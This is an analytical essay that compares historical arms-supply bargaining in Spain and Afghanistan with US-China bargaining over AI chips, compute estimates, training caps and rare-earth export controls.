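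If every country had kept the ban on aid to both sides in the Spanish Civil War, it might have helped the Republic. In the first weeks of the war, Franco relied on German and Italian aircraft to fly his best troops from Morocco to the mainland, and Italy later sent him more than 70,000 men. Without foreign aid, the Republic would have lost its Soviet tanks, but the rebels might have lost more. The ban applied equally to both sides but favoured the rebels. This was mainly because Germany and Italy were the most willing to break it, while Britain and France, the Republic's likeliest suppliers, largely complied.

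The committee also discussed sending foreign fighters home. Withdrawing equal numbers from each side would have left Franco with most of his Italians and the Republic with few of its foreign volunteers, so Britain proposed in 1938 that the side with more foreign fighters withdraw more of them. The plan never took effect. The Republic sent its volunteers home that autumn anyway, while Italy withdrew 10,000 men and kept the rest in Spain until Franco won.

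### The arms transfer talks, 1977-78

The next attempt covered arms sales in general. President Jimmy Carter wanted to reduce American weapons exports, but his officials thought he could not go far alone. According to NZPA's November 1977 news report *New talks on arms*, they said Western countries would find it hard to limit their sales without an understanding with Moscow. The Conventional Arms Transfer Talks opened in Washington the next month.

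Negotiators could take a functional approach, with rules about types of weapons and the conditions for selling them, or a regional one, with limits on sales to particular parts of the world. In the spring of 1978, the United States preferred to begin with general rules, partly because it had no regional proposals ready, but planned to raise particular regions soon afterwards, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1978). Talks in Helsinki that summer went well enough for the State Department to predict "concrete results" from the next round, in Mexico City.

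The United States then proposed discussing Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where it worried about Soviet arms. The Soviet Union suggested adding West Asia and East Asia, which would have brought American sales to Iran and possible Western sales to China into the talks. The White House told its delegation not to discuss either Asian region. NZPA's *Arms-limit talks sag* reported that the Mexico City round ended on 15 December 1978, after ten days, with only a promise to meet again in Helsinki, with no date set. The two sides never held the Helsinki meeting.

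Each government blamed the other. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Carter that the Americans had proposed only the regions that interested them. In the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Soviet Government*, the Soviets complained that Washington "sharply changed course" and declined a meeting it had already agreed to. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*, Brown argued against discussing the Soviet regions merely in exchange for talks about Africa. He also wanted the two sides to agree on regions before either proposed any restraint.

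A swap might have been possible if Moscow had cared more about American arms in Iran than about its own sales to Africa, and Washington had felt the reverse. Each could then have given up what mattered less to it. But just discussing limits could damage a patron's relations with its clients and lead them to seek another patron, a risk that negotiators limiting battleships had not faced. The shah of Iran was losing control of his country that December, and public talks about limiting his weapons would have suggested that Washington was ready to abandon him. Carter announced diplomatic relations with China on the day the talks ended, and Beijing would hardly have welcomed a discussion with Moscow about what arms it could buy.

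### Afghanistan: who should stop first?

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 to support a communist government that was losing control of the country. The United States, Saudi Arabia and China armed the Islamic rebels, known as the mujahidin, and Pakistan's military intelligence service distributed the weapons. By the mid-1980s neither side seemed able to win.

Washington's first concern was to get the Soviet army out of Afghanistan. Jack Matlock, then an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, recalled that in 1985 Reagan was willing to stop arming the rebels if the Soviet troops left, even if Moscow continued to supply Kabul. The American and Soviet governments seemed close to such a deal in December 1987, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), an American research group. Secretary of State George Shultz said that American support would end 60 days after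 the withdrawal began.

Within three months, it had become clear that the Soviet army would leave anyway, and at least 76 senators had backed a demand that American aid continue until Soviet aid stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Praise the Afghan Symmetry*. The United States now wanted more and proposed that both patrons stop supplying arms, which diplomats called negative symmetry. Moscow refused, citing its treaty obligations to Kabul. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained that the Americans had made their earlier promise only because they never expected the Soviet Union to withdraw.

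Moscow and Washington also disagreed about whether their clients in Afghanistan had equal rights to weapons. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American negotiator Michael Armacost said both accepted that a legitimate government could receive arms. Moscow considered the Kabul government legitimate, but Washington did not. The same question had arisen in the Spanish Civil War, when the non-intervention policy treated the recognised government and the rebels alike.

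Shevardnadze eventually suggested leaving arms supplies out of the deal. The Geneva Accords of April 1988 set a timetable for the Soviet withdrawal and obliged Pakistan to stop aid from crossing its border. But the United States declared that it would supply the rebels as long as Moscow supplied Kabul, an arrangement called positive symmetry. The Soviet side agreed not to treat this as a violation. Shultz said publicly that his government would "meet restraint with restraint". The next day the national security adviser, Colin Powell, rebuked him in a letter, writing that Reagan expected the rebels to receive what they needed, regardless of what Moscow sent to Kabul.

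| Date | Proposal on arms supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | The United States stops, while Soviet aid to Kabul may continue | Near agreement, then Washington asks for more |
| Early 1988 | Both stop, at American request | Moscow refuses |
| April 1988 | Either may supply while the other does | Takes effect |
| December 1988 | Everyone stops, at Soviet request | Washington refuses |
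| December 1990 | Both stop on a fixed date | Soviet hardliners block it |
| September 1991 | Both stop by 1 January 1992 | Takes effect |

By the end of 1988, the superpowers had reversed their positions. When Gorbachev proposed that all countries stop their aid, American officials objected that Moscow had been speeding up its deliveries, so a ban would leave the Kabul government with larger stockpiles. They also expected that government to fall within six to twelve months without any deal, according to Human Rights Watch. This expectation gave Washington little reason to give up its own aid in exchange for a Soviet cutoff.

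### How dependent was Kabul?

The last Soviet troops left on 15 February 1989. President Najibullah's government survived another three years and two months, more than three times as long as the longest American estimate.

Reagan wrote in 1988 that the Kabul government could not hold power without the Soviet army, and the CIA and Pakistani intelligence both expected it to fall soon after the army withdrew. But the troops had also been a burden to the government. In *Post-Cold War State Disintegration* (1993), the political scientist Barnett Rubin notes that they had provoked national resistance, and that for many rebels the holy war ended when they left. Najibullah could now present himself as a nationalist defending the country against fighters backed by Pakistan. Rival rebel groups began to kill each other's commanders.

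The forecast failed its first test in March 1989, when Pakistani intelligence organised an attack on the eastern city of Jalalabad. The rebels did not coordinate with one another, and the garrison, which feared a massacre, refused to surrender. The Americans knew a lot about the weapons but had misjudged the will and skill of both clients. An Indian official, Gopi Arora, had judged the situation more accurately in 1988, when he told the American ambassador in Delhi that the government was stronger than the rebels claimed and was unlikely to fall after the withdrawal.

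Kabul depended heavily on Soviet supplies. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms and Afghanistan* put these at $2 billion to $3 billion a year after Soviet troops left, compared with at least $200 million a year from the CIA to the rebels. If each superpower had cut $200 million, the United States might have ended its entire programme, while the Soviet Union would have kept at least 90 percent of its own. On these figures, a complete stop would have taken ten to fifteen times as much from Kabul as from the rebels. But dollars are a poor measure of what each side would have lost, partly because the rebels had other suppliers. When Washington decided in late 1989 to stop giving weapons to the radical commander Gulbuddin Hikmatyar, Saudi Arabia made up the difference.

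By 1990 some Americans better understood what kept Najibullah in power. *Consolidating Victory in Afghanistan* (1990), an advocacy paper, said his government survived largely because of Soviet military aid. Moscow's refusal to stop the aid in 1988 suggests it already thought the aid was important, though its treaty and reputation were also at stake.

When the superpowers agreed to stop sending aid to Afghanistan, diplomats expected the two sides' stores of weapons to last another two years. Kabul fell much sooner, about fifteen weeks after the cut-off. Its government had used Soviet aid to build up militias as well as to equip its army. The strongest militia belonged to Abdul Rashid Dostam, an Uzbek general in the north, who rebelled in January 1992 and joined forces with some of the mujahidin. In March President Najibullah announced he would hand over power to an interim government, and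 the next day Dostam's coalition seized the main northern city. By 16 April Najibullah was hiding in a United Nations office.

The timing is strong evidence that Najibullah's government needed a patron, but not that it ran out of weapons. The Soviet Union and its aid were gone, Najibullah had promised to resign, and his non-Pashtun officers already resented his reliance on fellow Pashtuns, the country's largest ethnic group. Any of these could have convinced a general to change sides, and an estimate based on ammunition stocks included none of them.

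The war continued after the aid stopped. The agreement did not disarm or merge the Afghan armies, and rival groups fought over Kabul, where some observers estimated that at least 4,000 people had died by November 1992. *Civil war termination* (2013), by Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin, gives one reason such groups may keep fighting. If they share power, each risks that the other will later seize all of it and destroy them. Ending foreign aid does not necessarily remove that risk. Some outside help also continued. According to Rubin, Hikmatyar kept bringing in weapons from Pakistan with help from its intelligence service, although Pakistan had officially supported the settlement.

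### Successful bargaining or a patron's collapse?

The 1991 agreement is the only one of these attempts in which rival patrons promised to stop supplying arms and the main flows then did stop. It followed several years of talks. After Jalalabad, Washington gave up on a quick victory and began to worry about which rebels might win. By the spring of 1990 it again supported negative symmetry. In December 1990 Shevardnadze and Secretary of State James Baker met in Houston and nearly agreed on the main terms, but hardliners in Moscow made Shevardnadze refuse a fixed date. He resigned soon afterwards.

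Hikmatyar's party opposed the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and Saudi Arabia suspended its funding for a time. In March 1991 Pakistan helped the rebels capture the town of Khost, but the rebels looted it and failed to set up a government there. After these events, Pakistan's leaders and the Saudis became more willing to accept a settlement. An agreement between the superpowers alone would have left the rebels with two of their main backers.

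The last obstacle was Najibullah's supporters in the Soviet army, who lost their influence over policy after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Country Studies' *The Demise of the Soviet Union, 1991* calls the effect immediate. On 13 September, Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Boris Pankin, agreed to end all weapons deliveries by 1 January.

The talks produced the terms and brought in the other suppliers, but the deal went through only after the people in Moscow who most wanted to keep arming Kabul had lost power. Bargaining alone was probably not enough, since most of the same terms were on the table in Houston and the two sides did not make a deal there. The collapse of Soviet power doesn't fully explain the deal either, because it gave the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan no reason to promise to stop arming their side just as it was about to gain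 the upper hand.

By then neither superpower had much to lose by stopping. Moscow would save billions of dollars that it badly needed, and Washington had already achieved its main aim and distrusted some of the people it was arming. In the earlier arithmetic, each side's net loss from giving up the input had fallen close to zero, so almost any exchange would have suited them. Bargaining is very different when both governments still want their clients to win. The Soviet Union ceased to exist less than a week before the cut-off date, so nobody found out whether it would have kept its promise once Kabul was in danger.

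## How much leverage do chips and compute give?

In Afghanistan, American officials knew a lot about the weapons but misjudged what the two sides could do with them. Governments bargaining over AI chips would start with less information, because nobody has published a reliable count of the chips in China. They would also have to estimate how good the chips are, how well their owners use them, and how much the chips improve AI models.

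### How many chips does China have?

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips he could identify. His total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's AI computing power.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
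| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Company filings and reports give a fairly good idea of legal imports and Chinese production. For smuggled and rented chips, Zakaria ran simulations that repeatedly drew each unknown quantity from a plausible range. Excluding the rented chips, which are outside China, leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country, or 9 percent of the world's total. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

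Some published figures are lower because they cover less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch count that attributes only 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips to China, but the count seems to leave out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

The estimates near 1.8 million are not fully independent, because Zakaria took many of his inputs from Epoch. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI companies seem to need and also arrived at 2.8 million, including rented chips. Its author admitted that both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

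An official Chinese figure may still leave the country's AI computing power unclear. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that put it at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit calculations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

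### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each seems to sell, which gives about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

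The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. If the alleged 300,000 chips were 80 percent of the total, the total would be 375,000; at 10 percent, it would be 3 million, before subtracting any chips that never reached China.

A single court case can shift estimates of chip smuggling considerably. In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers made by the American company Supermicro, and ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Estimates of smuggled computing power also depend on the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates 23 percent more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more smuggled computing power, because it assumes that smugglers brought in more of the newest models.

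Estimates of rented capacity differ even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is so wide because cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk thinks that delays in sending data make these chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The objection seems right, because a training run inside one foreign data centre doesn't need constant communication with China. But rented chips give the United States some leverage, because it could order American cloud companies to cut off their Chinese customers.

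### How much does China make?

In June 2025 the US export-control official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025*. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. The consultancy SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis also found that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If Kessler was counting only what Chinese factories could make, the stockpile might explain much of the difference.

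Confusing dies with chips can also cause errors. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Huawei's leading chips contain two dies each, so this would be enough for only 800,000 chips. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million finished chips in 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations.

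Epoch calculates that these chips equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. That puts Huawei's output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The comparison leaves out other American designs, such as Google's TPU chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who supports tighter export controls, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States.

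SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would stop being the bottleneck. Epoch AI now considers the main constraint to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside the processor. It expects only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use Chinese HBM, with the rest relying on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or on slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. Epoch thinks Huawei would reach only 11 percent even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers.

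### Who supplies China's market?

Chinese suppliers can hold a large share of the Chinese market while producing a small share of world output. The research firm TrendForce projects that they will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026 and that the foreign share will fall from 34 percent to 21 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) gives Chinese products a share of nearly 90 percent, but that figure is for high-end AI chips, not AI servers.

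Analysts disagree even about Chinese suppliers' past market share. TrendForce's figures imply that they had about 66 percent of the server market in 2025. IDC, a research firm, put Chinese chipmakers' share of the market for servers with AI accelerators at nearly 41 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The two firms may classify chips differently. An earlier TrendForce forecast, in SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025), gave foreign suppliers 42 percent and local suppliers 40 percent in 2025. The remaining 18 percent was probably chips that Chinese cloud companies design for themselves, and analysts might differ on whether to count those as Chinese supply.

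These shares are a better measure of Washington's power to withhold chips than of China's total computing power. China can lower the foreign share by buying fewer foreign chips, even if its computing power then grows more slowly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 3 million of them would also exceed the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in the country. But Beijing has let only a few companies buy H200s, in limited quantities, which suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than a quick increase in computing power.

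China is also vulnerable through the wider chip trade. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one, based on how industries use each other's products. Taiwan makes many of the chips that both economies use, so Washington could not necessarily impose the full loss from such a shock on China.

### Why different measures rank the same chips differently

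H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed, which matters a lot in training. But when a model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's internal numbers from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that data, may then matter more than peak speed.

Nvidia's H20 has 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 reads 4 terabytes of data per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for an H100, so by memory bandwidth the same H20s equal almost 1.8 million H100s. Their H100-equivalent count therefore varies eightfold depending on the measure, while ChinaTalk's range for all of China's computing power, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, spans less than threefold.

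The gap between the newest Chinese and American chips also looks smaller when measured by bandwidth. Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, using a rough price for each.

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 13.5 petaFLOP/s | 2 petaFLOP/s | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 times |
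| Peak speed per dollar | 0.34 teraFLOP/s | 0.10 teraFLOP/s | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

Using correct specifications, Huawei could argue that its chip is half as good as Nvidia's, and Washington could argue that it is about a seventh as good. The price comparison is less certain because Epoch had to assume that the 950DT costs $20,000.

Export controls have given Nvidia a reason to exploit these differences. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but had slower connections. The 2023 rules limited speed much more strictly, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a slow chip with fast memory. Naval designers did much the same when they built cruisers to the exact limits of the Washington treaty.

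American rules now consider both a chip's processing performance and its memory bandwidth. According to the news site Forkast, since January 2026 the government has reviewed licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Its B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, based on the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

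Neither number covers interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, which together equal about 295 H100s by ChinaTalk's figures. An Nvidia rack of 72 B200s equals about 180. The Huawei system therefore has more total speed, although each of its chips has less than half the connection bandwidth of an Nvidia chip. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI notes that distant chips in them will have to share connections and that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well this will work.

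Even a good measure can go out of date. Epoch AI created an inference index that also accounts for memory and connections between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A limit based only on H100-equivalents would have missed much of this growth.

### How well do owners use their chips?

Software strongly affects how much of a chip's peak speed its owner gets. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also says the choice of inference software alone can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Nobody has published an average efficiency figure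 for all Chinese data centres, so an outside government can't apply a known discount to Huawei's specifications.

The discount is probably shrinking. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power some training runs. As more developers use Ascend chips, Huawei will find more faults in its software.

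Chinese chips also use more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas a real H100 and its share of the server need about 1.3. An analyst who assumed the site contained H100s would estimate from its power use that it had about 133,000 of them, which is 65 percent too many. China has plenty of power, so this inefficiency may raise its costs more than it limits its computing. The site has only 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

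How owners divide their chips between tasks also matters. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Suppose an American company has a million H100-equivalents and uses half of them for research, while a Chinese company has 400,000 and uses 80 percent. The American company has 2.5 times as many chips but only 1.6 times as many for research. The Chinese company gives up customers and revenue by using a larger share of its chips for research.

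National totals can also hide how widely the chips are spread. By the same Epoch estimate, OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as all of China, where several large companies compete for the chips.

### How quickly does a fixed cap lose its effect?

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a training run at a fixed cap could match, after two years, what a run nine times larger can do today. The 2025 draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP is less than a hundredth the size of that year's largest training runs. The last column of the table shows how long it would take a run at that cap to match one a hundred times larger.

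| Improvement per year | Effective loosening after two years | Time to match a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 1.7 years |

Each rate comes from a different way of measuring progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is almost a threefold reduction each year. The 95 percent range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which implies a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

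The rate of 6 comes from later work at Epoch AI that combined many tests of AI ability into a single scale. These tests can detect improvements from better training data and practice at reasoning, which may do little for text prediction. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who co-wrote the draft agreement, estimated a rate of about 16 by looking at how quickly developers can match an existing result with less computing. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's answers, so they may need much less computing than the leader did.

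A treaty would have to deal with both kinds of progress. If it stopped everyone from training stronger models, followers would have no new leading models to copy, and the rate of 16 would probably be too high in the long run. But followers could still learn from models that existed before the cap.

The rates may also be too high for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Developers restricted to small runs would gain less from these methods and have less computing for the experiments that lead to new ones.

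A fixed cap would still slow progress, because growth in computing power has contributed a lot to it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold without a cap and threefold with one. If methods improve sixteenfold, it grows 48-fold without a cap and 16-fold with one, so a cap would remove a much smaller part of the growth.

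Negotiators could lower the cap to keep up with better methods, but they would have to agree on how fast to lower it. After two years, the 10^24 cap would have to fall to about 10^23 if methods improved threefold each year, and to about 4 × 10^21 if they improved sixteenfold each year. The lower figure is below the threshold where the draft agreement would begin to monitor training.

Lower caps are also harder to enforce. About 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. If methods improved sixfold a year, fewer than 30 of these chips could produce an equally good model in the same time two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

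### Why aren't Chinese models further behind?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A rough calculation gives the gap that computing power alone would produce. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China. If American developers also used 7.2 times as much to train their best models, and both countries had the same methods, Chinese developers would need methods to improve by a factor of 7.2 to match today's American models. That would take 22 months if methods improved threefold a year, 13 months if they improved sixfold and 8.5 months if they improved sixteenfold.

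The actual gap is shorter than all of these, so something must partly offset China's shortage of chips. Chinese companies may put more of their computing into their best models or rent enough abroad to make the difference smaller than 7.2. They may also be better at saving computing, since they have had more reason to learn how. Feith, who thinks computing power will probably decide the contest, acknowledges that China has world-class engineers.

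Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Feith says that Chinese companies do this on a large scale without permission and calls it "mass IP theft". Distillation would let them benefit from American computing power without owning the chips. But a company that relies on it needs someone else to build the stronger model first, so distillation better explains how the company could follow closely than how it could take the lead.

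No public evidence shows how much of the gap each cause explains. They also overlap, because skilled researchers find better methods and get more out of distillation. The seven-month average depends on the tests in Epoch's index, and developers can train their models to do well on popular tests.

A country's AI models can also be nearly as good as a rival's but used much less. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices in China may explain part of the difference, but a company without enough chips can't serve many customers even if its model is excellent. A cap on chips could therefore have a larger effect on how many people and businesses use AI than on the quality of the best model.

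### Is computing power decisive or overrated?

Feith and the Council on Foreign Relations argue that the United States has a large lead in the input that matters most, and that Huawei has little chance of catching up. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said a shortage of advanced chips limits them. These leaders would know, but they could also be using the shortage to excuse weaker products. Governments can also count chips more easily than they can measure good ideas.

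The opposing view is that better methods and Chinese chips are making the American lead less valuable. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said in a South China Morning Post article (reprinted in The Korea Times) that Beijing has become more confident about supplying its own chips. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases are consistent with this view. But Feith suggests that some officials may be waiting for permission to buy better chips, or that Chinese companies may already be getting them through smuggling and rental.

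The evidence so far suggests that computing power helps a country lead and serve many users more than it stops a rival from following several months behind. The United States would therefore give up a real advantage under an equal cap, but probably a smaller one than the 25-fold difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's output implies.

The next few years should provide a better test. Epoch expects Huawei's output to remain a tiny fraction of Nvidia's through 2028. If computing power is decisive, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow well beyond seven months. If the gap stays the same while Chinese companies smuggle and rent few chips, computing power probably matters less than Feith believes. A Chinese company could also provide strong evidence by training a leading model entirely on Huawei chips, without using answers from American models.

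Smugglers' prices are another clue. Buyers in China have often paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so they clearly valued Nvidia's chips. If the premium fell while controls and enforcement stayed equally strict, it would probably be because Chinese buyers were finding good substitutes or needed fewer chips. A fall after Washington relaxed its controls would be much weaker evidence of either, because legal supply would also bring the price down.

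## What have the United States and China traded in their talks over chips and minerals?

Since December 2024, Washington and Beijing have several times cut off supplies the other wanted and then partly restored them. Each cutoff tested how much the other side depended on those supplies, which neither government could learn from trade statistics or the other's statements. But a short cutoff mostly shows the damage in the first few months, before buyers have time to find other suppliers.

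### Gallium first, then magnets

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for wider American controls on chip technology. The metals go into products ranging from semiconductors to military equipment. Beijing probably hoped the ban would discourage further controls, but it didn't. The Biden administration issued another large set of chip rules the next month, and in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Meanwhile, unusually large amounts of antimony reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

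China's next export controls did far more damage. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and in May Ford stopped work at its Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Some European car-parts makers also halted production lines.

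The two governments cut their tariffs at talks in Geneva that month, but magnets remained scarce. Washington accused Beijing of breaking its word and blocked sales of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts to China. In London in June, China agreed to speed up the magnet licences and the United States agreed to lift its newest restrictions.

Reinsch of CSIS thinks American officials expected China to yield first. If so, they underestimated how quickly a magnet shortage would reach American factories. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), Beijing's export controls helped push Washington to back down. But China agreed to trade the magnets when it could have withheld them, so it presumably wanted the American software and engine parts.

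### What a market share leaves out

The Straits Times gives US Geological Survey estimates of China's share of world production in 2025. The last column of the table shows how much producers elsewhere would have to expand to replace all of China's output.

| Mineral | China's share | Expansion needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Primary low-purity gallium | 99% | 100-fold |
| Natural graphite | about 80% | 5-fold |
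| Mined antimony | 36% | 1.6-fold |

The Survey also names China as the leading producer of germanium, but doesn't give its share.

These shares can overstate a supplier's power to cut off a buyer, especially when a ban covers only one country. Suppose the United States uses 10 percent of the world's antimony. Mines outside China produce more than six times that amount, so American buyers could get enough if other countries bought more from China. Traders can also resell Chinese metal to American buyers. Some buyers can switch materials, such as from natural to synthetic graphite, and others have stockpiles.

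In other cases the share understates China's power. The 36 percent for antimony counts only mining, but Chinese smelters also process ore from other countries. A shortage of a cheap part can also delay production of an expensive product. If a $40,000 car contains $100 worth of magnets, a carmaker short of $1 million worth of magnets can't finish 10,000 cars, worth $400 million in total.

China's magnet controls had more effect on Washington than its gallium controls, although market share alone would suggest that gallium was one of China's best sources of leverage. One likely reason is that the magnet controls applied to every country, so Americans couldn't easily buy Chinese magnets through a third country. Carmakers also had small stocks of magnets and no quick substitute.

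### The H20 and the Busan truce

The United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the magnet deal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions a negotiating chip. Washington evidently thought that China wanted the H20 enough to trade something for it. But Chinese regulators soon questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They may have been protecting Huawei's sales or holding out for a better American chip.

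The next confrontation began that September, when Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In October Beijing added five more rare earths to its controls. It also said foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

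Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to ease their trade restrictions. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and reduced its tariffs. China suspended its October controls for a year and then suspended the 2024 mineral ban.

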